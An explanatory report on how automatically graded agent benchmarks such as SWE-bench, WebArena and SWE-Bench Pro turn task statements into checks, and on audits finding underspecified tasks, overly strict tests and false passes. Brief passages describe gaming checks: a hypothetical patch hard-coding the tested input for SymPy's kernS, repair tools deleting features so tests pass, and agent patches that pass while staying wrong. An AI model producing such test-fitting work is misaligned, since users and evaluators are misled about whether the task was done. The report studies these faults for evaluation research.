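# Underspecified tasks and false passes in automatically graded agent benchmarks

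## How a written task becomes an automatic verdict

An agent benchmark is a collection of tasks for measuring what an AI agent can do. An agent here is a language model that works in steps, reading files or web pages, running commands or clicking buttons, and looking at the results until it ends the attempt. Each task starts with a task statement in ordinary language, such as a bug report or a request to look something up in an online shop. It ends with a check, which is a program, a set of software tests or sometimes a second language model that marks the agent's result as pass or fail. The score is the share of tasks the agent passes, usually called the resolve rate in software benchmarks.

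A benchmark can run cheaply and often because no person checks the individual results. Someone therefore has to convert each written task into a program that accepts right results and rejects wrong ones, including results nobody has thought of yet. Since 2024, auditors of several benchmarks have found many tasks where this conversion went wrong. SWE-bench (software) and WebArena (the web), both from 2023, show how the conversion works.

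### From a bug report to a test run

GitHub is a site where programmers store and discuss code. Someone who finds a bug in a project opens an issue describing it. Someone who can fix it opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the project's files, which the maintainers merge if they approve. Careful contributors also include tests, short programs that call the project's code and report a failure when the answer is wrong.

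Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from pull requests. They collected about 93,000 from 12 popular Python projects and kept 11,407 candidates that the maintainers had merged, that resolved at least one issue and that changed a test file. A script then split each pull request by file path. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the hidden tests, which decide the verdict and which the agent never sees. The remaining changes became the reference patch, the human-written fix. The task statement is the title and text of the issue or issues that the pull request resolved.

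Jimenez and colleagues next ran the hidden tests twice, once on the project before the fix and once with the reference patch applied. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second are fail-to-pass tests, and they are supposed to show that the issue is gone. Tests that pass both times are pass-to-pass tests, and they guard against a fix that breaks something else. The researchers discarded every candidate that would not install or run, or that had no fail-to-pass test, which left 2,294 tasks. A no-op, a submission that changes nothing, therefore cannot pass, because at least one test failed on the unchanged project.

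One of these tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. Its function kernS reads a formula typed as text, and SymPy's developers recommend it in their documentation for formulas that the library would otherwise simplify automatically as it reads them. Somebody noticed that kernS crashed on "(2*x)/(x-1)" and opened an issue titled "kernS: 'kern' referenced before assignment". The body consists of a few lines of code that reproduce the crash, along with Python's error message. The error means that the function tried to read a variable before giving it a value.

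The pull request that fixed the bug added one line to the project's tests. The line asserts that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The test fails on the old code because the call crashes, and it passes on the repaired code.

An agent that attempts this task gets the issue text and a copy of the SymPy repository from just before the fix. It has to hand in a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. The grading program then

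1. resets the repository to its original state and installs it,
2. adds the hidden tests,
3. applies the agent's patch, with one attempt at automatic repair if the patch is malformed,
4. runs the tests and compares the log with the two recorded lists.

The agent resolves the task only if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the log counts as failed, and there is no partial credit. Jimenez and colleagues distinguish six possible outcomes for a patch that applies cleanly. Five of them score zero, including the one where the patch fixes the issue but breaks some older behaviour.

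The kernS task comes from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a 500-task subset that software developers had screened by hand. OpenAI presents it as an example of a sound task, and the annotators gave it the best possible grade on both of their questions. The issue clearly describes the problem and includes an input that triggers the crash, and the test uses the same input.

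Even this issue leaves something to infer, because it doesn't specify what kernS should return. A programmer can work that out because the function reads formulas and this formula has only one sensible reading. What the agent can fairly be expected to know therefore depends on both the issue and the accompanying code. The agent can also choose how to repair the function. It could give the variable a value earlier, or rearrange the code so that the faulty line never runs without one, and the test would accept either.

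In the median SWE-bench task, the issue is about 140 words long, the reference patch changes around 15 lines, and there are 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test. The verdict on whether the agent fixed the issue therefore often depends on that one test. The developer who wrote it was working on a project that already had a particular fix, and didn't know the test would be used to judge other solutions. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure scores a patch against the behaviour of the reference solution.

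They also anticipated that some tests would call a new function by the name the pull request gave it, which someone who had read only the issue could not know. They therefore searched the logs of the first test run for the errors that a missing name produces and dropped the affected tasks. Later audits still found many faulty tasks in the benchmark.

### From an instruction to an inspected website

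Web tasks don't come with pull requests whose tests can be reused, and live websites change from day to day. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoids those changes by using self-hosted sites: an online shop with about 90,000 products, a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, a GitLab site for shared code, and the administration pages of a web store. It also provides a map, an offline Wikipedia, a calculator and a scratchpad. Whoever runs the benchmark can reset each site to the same starting state, so one agent's purchases don't appear in another agent's order history.

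Zhou and colleagues wrote 241 templates from scratch and filled in their blanks to get 812 tasks. The template for "Create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one", for example, has a blank for each of the two sites.

In one task the user wants the agent to post on the forum to ask "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent starts logged in. At each step it receives a list of open tabs and the current page's address and content. The content can be a screenshot, raw HTML or an accessibility tree (a compact outline of the page's text, links and buttons). The agent responds with one action, such as clicking, typing into a field, scrolling, pressing a key, switching tabs or going to an address. In a successful run, it would find a suitable forum, open the form for a new post, write the question, submit it and issue a stop action. Agents in the original experiments had at most 30 steps.

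A small program then finds the address of the newest post, opens that page and pulls out the text. The task counts as passed if the address contains "/f/nyc", the forum for New York, and the text contains "a car in NYC". This is the first of WebArena's two kinds of check, the kind that inspects the site. It suits any task that is supposed to change something or end on a particular page.

Other tasks don't change anything on the site, so the check can only compare the agent's final answer with a reference. For "Find the customer name and email with phone number 8015551212", the answer must contain both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com". Depending on the task, the check requires identical text, looks for key phrases as in this example, or uses GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. A few requests are deliberately impossible, such as one for the shop's contact number, which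 the site doesn't list, and the expected answer to those is "N/A".

Zhou and colleagues chose to judge outcomes because earlier web benchmarks had often compared an agent's clicks with a recorded sequence, which penalises agents that reach the same result another way. SWE-bench's grading also doesn't depend on how a patch was produced. The two pipelines differ in who writes the check. WebArena's own team wrote both its instructions and its inspection programs, so the people who decided what should count as success also knew what they had asked for. That might make the checks fit the instructions more closely, but people who know what they meant can easily miss what they left out.

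### Permitted results and accepted results

Take one task and imagine every result an agent could possibly hand in: every patch to SymPy, say, or every state in which it could leave the forum. The task statement, read together with the materials supplied, permits some of these results. Call that set *P*. The check accepts some of them. Call that set *A*. In a perfect task the two sets are the same. Otherwise there are two ways to be wrong:

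- A **false fail** is a result in *P* but not in *A*. The work is correct and the check rejects it.
- A **false pass** is a result in *A* but not in *P*. The work is wrong or incomplete and the check accepts it.

Wrong verdicts are easy to construct for both tasks. On the customer look-up, an agent that answers "Miller, Sean, sean@gmail.com" has found the right customer, but it gets a false fail because its answer doesn't contain the string "Sean Miller". On the forum task, the check would give a false pass to a post in the New York forum reading "I just bought a car in NYC", even though the post contains no question.

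These two examples are invented, but false passes also happen in practice. *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, which introduces the software company ServiceNow's audited re-release of WebArena, describes a task that asks the agent to retrieve some data. The agent misunderstands, navigates to the page with the data, and stops without retrieving it. The original check tested only whether the agent had reached the right page, so it recorded a pass.

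The kernS task is also vulnerable to false passes. A patch could make the function recognise the exact text "(2*x)/(x-1)" and return the right formula for it, while leaving the crash in place for every similar input. The new test would pass, and unless one of the older tests happened to catch the trick, the agent would get credit for a bug it had not fixed. This doesn't contradict the annotators' top grade, because OpenAI had asked them to grade the risk of false fails, meaning whether the tests reject valid solutions. They could report an easily gamed test in a free-text field, but they did not grade every task for this.

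*P* often lacks the clear boundary it has had so far. For example, the check rejects a post in the New York forum that reads "Do I need a car if I move to New York City?" because it doesn't contain the phrase "a car in NYC". Some readers would call this a false fail, because the user wanted a question asked and the agent asked it. Others would point to the quotation marks in the instruction and say that the user's words belonged in the post. Both readings are reasonable, and nothing in the task settles which is correct.

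| | The check accepts | The check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Competent readers agree the result is permitted | correct pass | false fail |
| Competent readers disagree | disputed pass | disputed fail |
| Competent readers agree the result is not permitted | false pass | correct fail |

The middle row is for disagreement between people who have read carefully, not for slips. Zhou and colleagues had five computer science students attempt 170 of their tasks. The students succeeded 78% of the time, and half of their failures were slips, such as giving a travel distance when the task asked for a travel time, or only a name when it asked for a name and an email address.

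An automatic check can only pass or fail an answer, so somebody has to resolve disputed cases in advance. For WebArena's look-up tasks, two people annotated every answer, and a third decided when they disagreed. This produces a definite reference answer, but the agent still sees the same instruction that led the first two annotators to different answers.

A task is underspecified when its check requires something that a competent reader could not infer from the statement and the materials supplied. This depends on both the statement and the check, so you cannot tell whether a task is underspecified from the statement alone.

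Whether a task is underspecified depends on its check as well as its statement. One of WebArena's guidelines for writing tasks gives the example "post a greeting message on science subreddit", which leaves the wording open. The task is fair if the check accepts any greeting posted in the science forum, but underspecified if the check looks for the words "Hello everyone". Similarly, the kernS issue is clear and reproducible, but the task would become nearly impossible if a hidden test required the function to print a certain warning whenever it received such a formula.

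People also use "underspecified" more loosely. OpenAI's annotators graded how underspecified each issue text was, and graded the tests separately. A vague issue is a warning sign because it leaves more room for a check that accepts only one of several readings, but the task is unfair only if the check does so.

A benchmark designer can therefore repair an underspecified task either by adding the missing requirement to the statement or by loosening the check until it no longer enforces that requirement. Every loosening risks accepting results that *P* excludes, and in the extreme case, a check that accepts everything never produces a false fail but measures nothing. A designer who loosens checks to remove false fails must also watch for false passes.

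### Who relies on the scores

Researchers use the scores to track progress, which companies also advertise with them. In the original SWE-bench experiments, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026, the best reported result on the screened subset, SWE-bench Verified, was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The article also describes the score as a standard metric in announcements of new models.

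OpenAI has also used the scores in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it follows to identify capabilities that could lead to severe harm and decide which safeguards a model needs before release. In 2024, OpenAI listed SWE-bench as one of several evaluations for the "Medium" risk level in a category called Model Autonomy. The second version of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), split up that category and made AI self-improvement one of the three areas the company tracks most closely. Under this version, OpenAI uses evaluations to indicate when a model may have reached a capability threshold. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it.

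Other safety policies rely on scores even more directly. METR's *Pre Frontier Safety Framework*, a fill-in-the-blanks template from a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, treats a model as below its hazard thresholds only if the model underperforms on every listed benchmark. The benchmarks listed for weapons risks test biology knowledge, not agents, but the same reasoning applies to agent benchmarks.

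False passes make a model look more capable than it is, which can mislead people buying a coding assistant. False fails make it look less capable, so a company could conclude that a model is further from a danger threshold than it really is. This concern led to the 2024 clean-up of SWE-bench, after OpenAI found tasks that looked hard or impossible to solve and concluded that the benchmark was systematically underestimating its models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the cleaned version, citing tests that still rejected correct solutions and models that had seen the answers in training. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead.

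## Tests that demand what the task statement leaves out

A developer who writes tests for a bug fix has usually already made most of the decisions behind the fix, such as what to name a new function, which file to put it in, how to word an error message, and which related problems to fix in the same change. The tests depend on these decisions because a test must call code by name and compare the outcome with a specific expected result. Other maintainers then review the tests alongside the code, but they have no reason to ask whether the tests would also accept a different fix, since their project will only contain this one.

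SWE-bench uses those tests to grade patches by agents that made none of the decisions behind them. Jimenez and colleagues validated each task with two test runs, but these can't expose the mismatch because neither includes a second correct patch. A test that accepted only an exact copy of the reference patch would pass this validation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, gives much the same explanation. Contributors and maintainers write issues and pull requests for each other, often over long exchanges, so the description, the merged code and the tests don't always match. Unlike a human contributor, an agent can't ask for clarification when it is confused, and three SWE-bench tasks show the consequences.

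### The exact words of a warning

scikit-learn is a Python library for machine learning, and its `TfidfVectorizer` turns documents into tables of word weights. One of its methods has a setting named `copy`. A user noticed that the method ignores whatever value the caller supplies, and opened an issue titled "Copy param ignored in TfidfVectorizer". The issue contains two links to lines of code, a remark that the method never uses the parameter, and a question: "Is there anything I am missing?"

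This became SWE-bench task scikit-learn-14520, which OpenAI used in 2024 to illustrate problems with the original benchmark. An agent first has to work out whether the behaviour is a bug. If the setting should work, the fix is to pass the user's value to the code that does the copying. If the setting is a leftover, the project could delete it, or keep it and either correct the documentation or warn users that it has no effect. The maintainers chose the warning, though nothing in the issue favours it over the other options.

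The hidden test calls the method with `copy=True` and passes only if the library raises a `DeprecationWarning`, Python's standard warning that a feature is due to be removed. The test also checks the warning's text, which must begin "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22" and say in a second sentence that backward compatibility ends in version 0.24.

So an agent that makes the setting work fails, and so does one that guesses the maintainers' decision and warns users that "the copy parameter has no effect and will disappear in 0.24". A careful agent might infer the version numbers from how the project has retired other features, but the wording came from a pull request discussion that the agent never sees. OpenAI judges the task nearly impossible. Loosening the test to accept any deprecation warning would only partly fix the task, because the statement would still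 contain no hint that the maintainers wanted a warning.

### The name of a helper function

Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, comes with a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the issue behind task pylint-4551, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the annotations that state what kind of value a variable holds. The user makes the request clear with a three-line example in which a variable `a` has the hint `str`, and would like the diagram to contain "something like" `a : String`.

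The developer who implemented the change put a helper function named `get_annotation` in a file of utilities. The hidden tests begin by importing three functions from that file, including `get_annotation`. Python stops with an error if an imported name doesn't exist. An agent might call its helper `read_type_hint`, or add the same logic to an existing function. Even if the agent's diagrams were perfect, the test file would fail to load and none of the tests in it would run. SWE-bench counts a missing test as a failed one. OpenAI, which described this case in February 2026, notes that some models might happen to create such a function, but that a correct solution doesn't need one with this name.

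The import line also distorts how SWE-bench classifies tests. Because the import fails before the fix, every test in the file fails the first validation run and passes the second. SWE-bench therefore classifies them all as fail-to-pass, including any that check behavior the pull request didn't change.

Pylint-4551 remained in the benchmark after Jimenez and colleagues searched logs to remove such tasks. It also passed OpenAI's manual screening in 2024 and so was included in SWE-bench Verified. Changing either the test or the statement could still fix the task. A new test could run pyreverse on the user's example and inspect the diagram, which would take some work. Alternatively, the statement could name the function, which would take one sentence but reveal a little of the design.

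### Two problems that the statement never mentions

The third task, sympy-18199, concerns the SymPy function `nthroot_mod`. Given three whole numbers *a*, *n* and *p*, it looks for values of *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder on division by *p* (written *x*ⁿ ≡ *a* (mod *p*)). In the issue's example, *a* is 17 × 17, *n* is 5 and *p* is 17. Since *a* is divisible by 17, the remainder is 0 and *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function doesn't return it.

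The repair takes a line or two: if *p* divides *a*, return 0. When *p* is prime there is no other solution to find.

The pull request that fixed this bug also fixed two others and, according to its description, made the function support composite moduli, meaning values of *p* that aren't prime. Supporting these takes much more work than fixing the bug. An equation of the form *x*² ≡ *a* has at most two solutions modulo a prime, but *x*² ≡ 1 (mod 15) has four (1, 4, 11 and 14). The usual method splits the modulus into powers of primes, solves the equation for each and combines the answers.

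The hidden tests cover all three issues. A SWE-bench statement is supposed to include the text of every issue that the pull request resolved, but this one includes only the issue about the missing zero. OpenAI found that its models often made the only repair that the statement describes and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

In the pylint task, the agent does the requested work but in a different form from the one the tests require, whereas the SymPy tests check for work that nobody requested. In February 2026 OpenAI called the pylint kind "narrow" tests and the SymPy kind "wide" tests. By July it had renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". Its "prompt" is what this report calls a task statement.

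The new terms are better. A reader could easily take a "narrow" test for one that checks too little, which is a different fault with the opposite effect. The change from "wide tests" to "underspecified prompts" places the fault in the task statement instead of the test, although the tasks are the same. The definition also became stricter. In February a test was wide if it checked functionality that the description didn't specify. In July the missing requirement also had to be one that the agent could not reasonably infer, so a requirement that any programmer would infer from the surrounding code no longer counts as a fault. Some tasks fit both terms. In the scikit-learn task, the need for a warning is an unstated requirement and the wording of the warning is an unstated detail.

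### The 2024 screening of SWE-bench

OpenAI set out in 2024 to remove tasks like these from SWE-bench. Its engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks and used them to test prospective annotators. The 93 developers who passed were experienced in Python but not necessarily in the benchmark's 12 projects, so OpenAI gave them time to study each codebase before they judged its tasks.

Three developers separately graded each task in a random sample of 1,699 of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 3, they graded how underspecified the issue was and to what extent the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A 0 or 1 meant minor problems, and a 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed. OpenAI used the worst of the three grades and also removed any task for which someone reported another major fault.

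Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject correct work. These and other faults removed 68.3% of the sample, leaving about 540 tasks. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified from these by taking as many of the longer tasks as it could, then adding others at random to reach 500.

The two faults often occurred together. Since the filter removed 68.3% of the tasks in all, at least 31.1% must have had both, or about four fifths of those with an underspecified issue. A vague issue allows many solutions, and the tests from the pull request would usually accept only some of them. But at least 22.8% of the tasks had tests that an annotator considered unfair although no annotator objected seriously to the issue, so reading the task statements alone would not have revealed the problem.

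The 68.3% figure is best read as the share of tasks that at least one of three annotators distrusted, not as the share of SWE-bench that was broken. OpenAI describes the filter as probably overzealous. If each annotator wrongly rejected one sound task in ten, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the sound tasks would receive at least one bad grade and be removed. OpenAI accepted losing sound tasks because it wanted to be confident in the ones that remained.

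### What the screening missed

Between the summer of 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks, OpenAI ran its reasoning model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked every problem they reported.

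The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests were too strict about implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked functionality that the description left out in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins of OpenAI, gives the first two groups as 49 and 26 tasks.

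All 82 had passed the 2024 screening, so none of the three annotators who graded each task had given it a 2 or 3. A filter that rejects too many sound tasks can evidently still let faulty ones through, because taking the worst of three grades only helps when at least one annotator notices the fault.

Watkins's explanation for why they didn't, which she gave to Latent Space, is that a fault is much easier to find when you can look at a capable agent's best attempt than when you consider the task in the abstract. The pylint task makes this plausible. An import of `get_annotation` looks natural to someone reading the tests next to the reference patch, which contains that function, but arbitrary next to a working patch that doesn't. In 2024 agents were too weak to supply many good failed attempts. Glaese adds that three reviews were needed and that perhaps there should have been more.

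The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, though people often quote it for the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so faulty tasks were bound to be more common there. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500. That is a minimum, since the audit didn't cover the other 362, but it is well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% by the research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark itself. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

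If no agent could pass any of the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time. According to Latent Space, SWE-bench's creators still think the benchmark won't be used up until scores reach somewhere between 87% and 95%. Judging by the tests alone, that range is hard to reconcile with an 83.6% ceiling, but some models do pass supposedly impossible tasks because they remember the original fix from their training data. Glaese thinks that at scores this high, further gains partly reflect how well an agent guesses function names.

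### How SWE-Bench Pro tried to close the gap

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues, who describe the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), knew that tests from pull requests reject valid solutions. They rewrote the statements of underspecified tasks instead of discarding the tasks as OpenAI had.

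Deng and colleagues had little choice, given the tasks they wanted. Their benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects: 731 in a public set, 858 that Scale AI holds back to check later for overfitting, and 276 from the private code of startups. They excluded small edits, and the average reference patch changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. Many tasks add a feature, so their tests call functions that don't exist in the original code. Larger changes also involve more decisions, and an agent might reasonably choose differently on any that the tests check.

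Deng and colleagues searched each project's history for pairs of consecutive versions in which the later one resolved a problem, rather than starting from issues. They split the difference between the two versions into tests and a reference patch, much as SWE-bench does. The text attached to such a change is often just a line. One example, about the address-book file format vCard, reads "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)" and has no description.

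Human writers expanded this line into a proper bug report, using whatever issues and discussions they could find. The report explains that the program imports versions 2.1 and 3.0 of the format but rejects 4.0, lists steps to reproduce the failure, and refers to the official specification. It also states that the importer should accept the new header, map the standard fields as it does for the older versions, and skip unknown properties without failing.

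The agent gets up to two further documents with each task. The first lists requirements that the writers derived from the tests and the reference patch. For example, if a test checks the log for a particular error message, a requirement gives the exact message. The second, which the writers added only where a task needed it, describes the interface by giving the names, locations, inputs and outputs of the functions and classes that the reference patch creates or changes.

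Deng and colleagues print one complete task, which comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to have a web page for every book. The bug report explains that Open Library's other sources sometimes lack data on a title and proposes Google Books as a fallback. Eight requirements follow. One gives the web address for requesting the data, and another requires the program to log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one result. The interface section lists four functions and two classes, among them `stage_from_google_books`, which takes an ISBN and returns true or false.

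This arrangement would have fixed all three SWE-bench tasks. One requirement would have included the exact text of scikit-learn's warning, another would have covered composite moduli, and the interface would have listed `get_annotation`.

It also changes the task. The requirements for the Open Library task name the variable that must contain `google_books`, the file in which the new function belongs and the existing method it must use to save its results. An agent with this list no longer designs much of the feature. This doesn't quite match Deng and colleagues' statement that the requirements specify behaviour and don't prescribe how to implement it, or Scale AI's promise, on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, of enough context to reproduce the reference patch "without prescribing an implementation". Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation measures how well a model implements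 a detailed request, not how well it resolves ambiguity.

Deng and colleagues tested how much the additions matter by removing them. With the full statement, OpenAI's GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7%. With only the bug report, the models resolved 8.4% and 8.2%, roughly a third as many. Yet Deng and colleagues write elsewhere that an agent should be able to solve each task from the bug report alone.

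They attribute the drop to false fails. Without the extra documents, agents produce more varied solutions, and the tests accept only a few of them. This probably explains much of the drop, since an agent that hasn't seen the name `stage_from_google_books` is unlikely to choose it. But the requirements also make the work easier. An agent that reads "skip the book if there is more than one result" no longer has to think of that case. The comparison covers only pass rates, so someone would have to read the failed patches to find out how many were correct.

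### Why faults remained in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then the best pass rate on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had audited the 731 tasks much as it had audited SWE-bench Verified.

An automated filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. These tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, investigated each task with access to the project. They could run the tests, study how models had failed, and check whether nearby code settled an apparent ambiguity. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgement. This review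 confirmed that 200 tasks were broken, 27.4% of the public set.

In the other review, five experienced engineers examined every flagged task. They had to form an opinion from the statement, the tests and the reference patch before they could consult the automated analysis, and they passed disagreements on for further investigation. They arrived at 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%, and sorted the faults into four categories:

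- Overly strict tests enforce an implementation detail that the statement doesn't give, and so reject other solutions that work.
- Underspecified prompts leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests exercise too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

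Low-coverage tests are the only category here that typically produces false passes. The two reviews also differed most on this category. The engineers chose it as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt from Open Library that calls for a single space where the hidden test expects two. An agent can pass only by departing from the instruction, so one that follows it gets a false fail.

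The figures from the three audits have different bases, which makes them easy to misread side by side:

| | August 2024 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public set |
| Tasks under human review | random sample of 1,699 | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers for each task | 3 | at least 6 | 5 |
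| Faulty, as a share of those tasks | 68.3% (one bad grade was enough) | 59.4% | 69.9% (agent review), 87.1% (engineers) |
| Faulty, as a share of the benchmark | about 68.3%, on the same rule | at least 16.4% | 27.4% (agent review), 34.1% (engineers) |

By these numbers, SWE-Bench Pro has more known faults than SWE-bench Verified, although its makers did more to explain each task. Part of the gap may come from differences between the audits, because the July review also counted low-coverage tests and used a broader filter. But the benchmark's design also gives reason to expect faults.

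Scale AI's reviewers could drop a hidden test if it was irrelevant to the description or too broad, and they threw out tasks that had no tests left. They did not rewrite tests, so the task statement had to mention everything the remaining tests enforced, however arbitrary. This means the writer has to read every test and describe each of its requirements in English. The task is underspecified if the writer overlooks a requirement, and misleading if the writer gets one slightly wrong, as with the two spaces.

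Even careful writers will make such mistakes when a task has many details. Suppose a writer gets each detail right 98% of the time, independently of the others. Then a task with 8 details has no mistakes about 85% of the time, and a task with 20 details only 67% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a third of the tasks in a benchmark of large changes could be faulty even if the writers were careful.

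The automatic validation doesn't catch translation errors either. Deng and colleagues ran the tests several times on each reference patch to make sure they passed every time. The reference patch inserts two spaces, so it passes the test regardless of what is in the statement. To notice the contradiction, somebody has to compare the statement with the test or see an agent follow the statement and fail.

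The underlying weakness is the benchmark's dependence on the original tests, which may reject a correct solution. Deng and colleagues had already listed this among the limitations in their paper, and they say that a benchmark would ideally have checks that can verify any valid solution. The July audit suggests that a fuller task statement can't make up for the lack of such checks, at least when people write the statements by hand for hundreds of tasks.

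### Replies from the benchmarks' makers

Scale AI does not appear to have responded publicly to the July audit. Its SWE-Bench Pro page still lists the rewriting of underspecified issues among the benchmark's strengths and ranks models by score, without mentioning OpenAI's findings.

Carlos Jimenez and John Yang, the lead authors on the original SWE-bench paper, also co-wrote the first audit, the 2024 screening. Ofir Press (2026), another of the benchmark's creators, has defended it against the later charge that models learned the answers in training. He points out that scores were close to zero at first, which they wouldn't have been if models had memorised the solutions. His defence doesn't address OpenAI's findings about the tests, because a test that requires the name `get_annotation` is unfair whether or not a model has seen that name before.

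OpenAI isn't a neutral auditor, because it sells coding models and benefits when people blame the tests for the models' failures. In its favour, Latent Space observed that OpenAI's own models were well behind the leaders on the benchmark it recommended in February, and OpenAI retracted the recommendation after models had reached 80%. Readers can also check the three SWE-bench cases themselves, since OpenAI has published the issue texts and, for scikit-learn and pylint, the offending lines of the tests.

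In July, OpenAI asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, so that the test writers would know from the start that they have to judge solutions they didn't write. It did not name a successor to SWE-Bench Pro.

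## Tests that pass incorrect code

Long before agent benchmarks existed, researchers in automated program repair learned how often incorrect code passes tests. Their tools try to fix bugs by changing a program until its tests pass. In 2015 Qi and colleagues examined patches that had passed their tests and found that most did little more than delete the feature with the bug. A deleted feature can't crash, so a test that only checks for the crash will pass. Martinez and colleagues checked 84 passing patches by hand that year and judged 11 of them correct. Researchers therefore call a patch that passes its tests "plausible" and reserve "correct" for one that behaves as intended. Smith and colleagues, also in 2015, found that tests hidden from the repair tool help to catch plausible patches that are wrong. SWE-bench also hides its tests. This stops an agent from writing code to fit them, but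 an agent that overlooks a case the tests omit will still pass.

### How a wrong patch gets through

A wrong patch can pass because the grading program never runs the test that would have caught it, because the tests it does run never reach the faulty code, or because they reach the code but check too little of what it does.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that the project tests elsewhere. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang et al., 2025) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. The issue asks Django to encode session data, which a site keeps about a visitor between page loads, in an older format when a certain setting has the value "sha1". A patch by an agent called CodeStory passes every test in the files the pull request changed. But it fails another Django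 test, which calls the function that decodes the old format, apparently because the new encoder and the old decoder don't match.

The grader can also run the right file but miss the faulty lines. In a SymPy task, CodeStory's patch catches errors of type `SympifyError` without defining that name. Python looks the name up only when an error occurs at that point in the code, and none of the hidden tests causes one, so the patch passes.

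Tests can also miss a fault in a line they run. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch for Sphinx, a documentation generator. Part of Sphinx turns parsed Python code back into text, and the task was to print expressions such as `A[1, 2]` without extra parentheses. The agent's patch drops the parentheses around every list of indices, including an empty one, so `A[()]` becomes `A[]`, which isn't valid Python. The original tests run the faulty line, but only with non-empty lists. A report of which lines the tests ran would not reveal the problem.

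### Comparing patches with the reference

Wang and colleagues measured how common incorrect patches are among those that pass on SWE-bench Verified. They used all 877 passing patches from the agents CodeStory, Learn-by-Interact and OpenHands.

They first ran every test file in the project on each agent's patch and on the reference patch, looking for tests that passed with the reference and failed with the agent's version. They reran those tests 20 times on the reference patch to remove flaky ones, which sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code. They also ignored tests of coding conventions, such as a check for stray spaces at the ends of lines. This left 68 patches, or 7.8%, that broke something the project's own developers test for. These 68 are hard to dispute, and a benchmark could catch them just by running more of the tests it already has.

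A project's existing tests can't settle whether the new behaviour is right, though, so Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to look for differences between an agent's patch and the reference. It works as follows:

1. It picks out functions affected by the patches and gives a language model, GPT-4o-mini, the context it needs to write tests for them.
2. The model writes tests that are meant to come out differently under the two patches.
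3. PatchDiff discards any test that enters the project's code through some other function, since that test doesn't examine only the functions in question.
4. It runs each remaining test 20 times under each patch and keeps the test only if it passes all 20 times under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Running all the developers' tests had missed more than four fifths of these. Two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found no differences in a subset of 133 patches where PatchDiff found 56. Both had trouble running in these projects, and they are designed to run as much code as possible rather than to find an input on which two patches behave differently.

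In the SymPy task sympy-22714, a patch can fix the reported bug and still be incorrect. SymPy's geometry code refuses to create a point with an imaginary coordinate and raises the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". With automatic simplification switched off, it raised the same error for points whose coordinates were real, and the issue is a request to fix this. One agent's patch never raises the error while simplification is off, so it accepts imaginary coordinates as well as real ones. This removes a safeguard, which nobody requested. Distinguishing this patch from a correct one requires a test with an imaginary coordinate, because both accept real coordinates.

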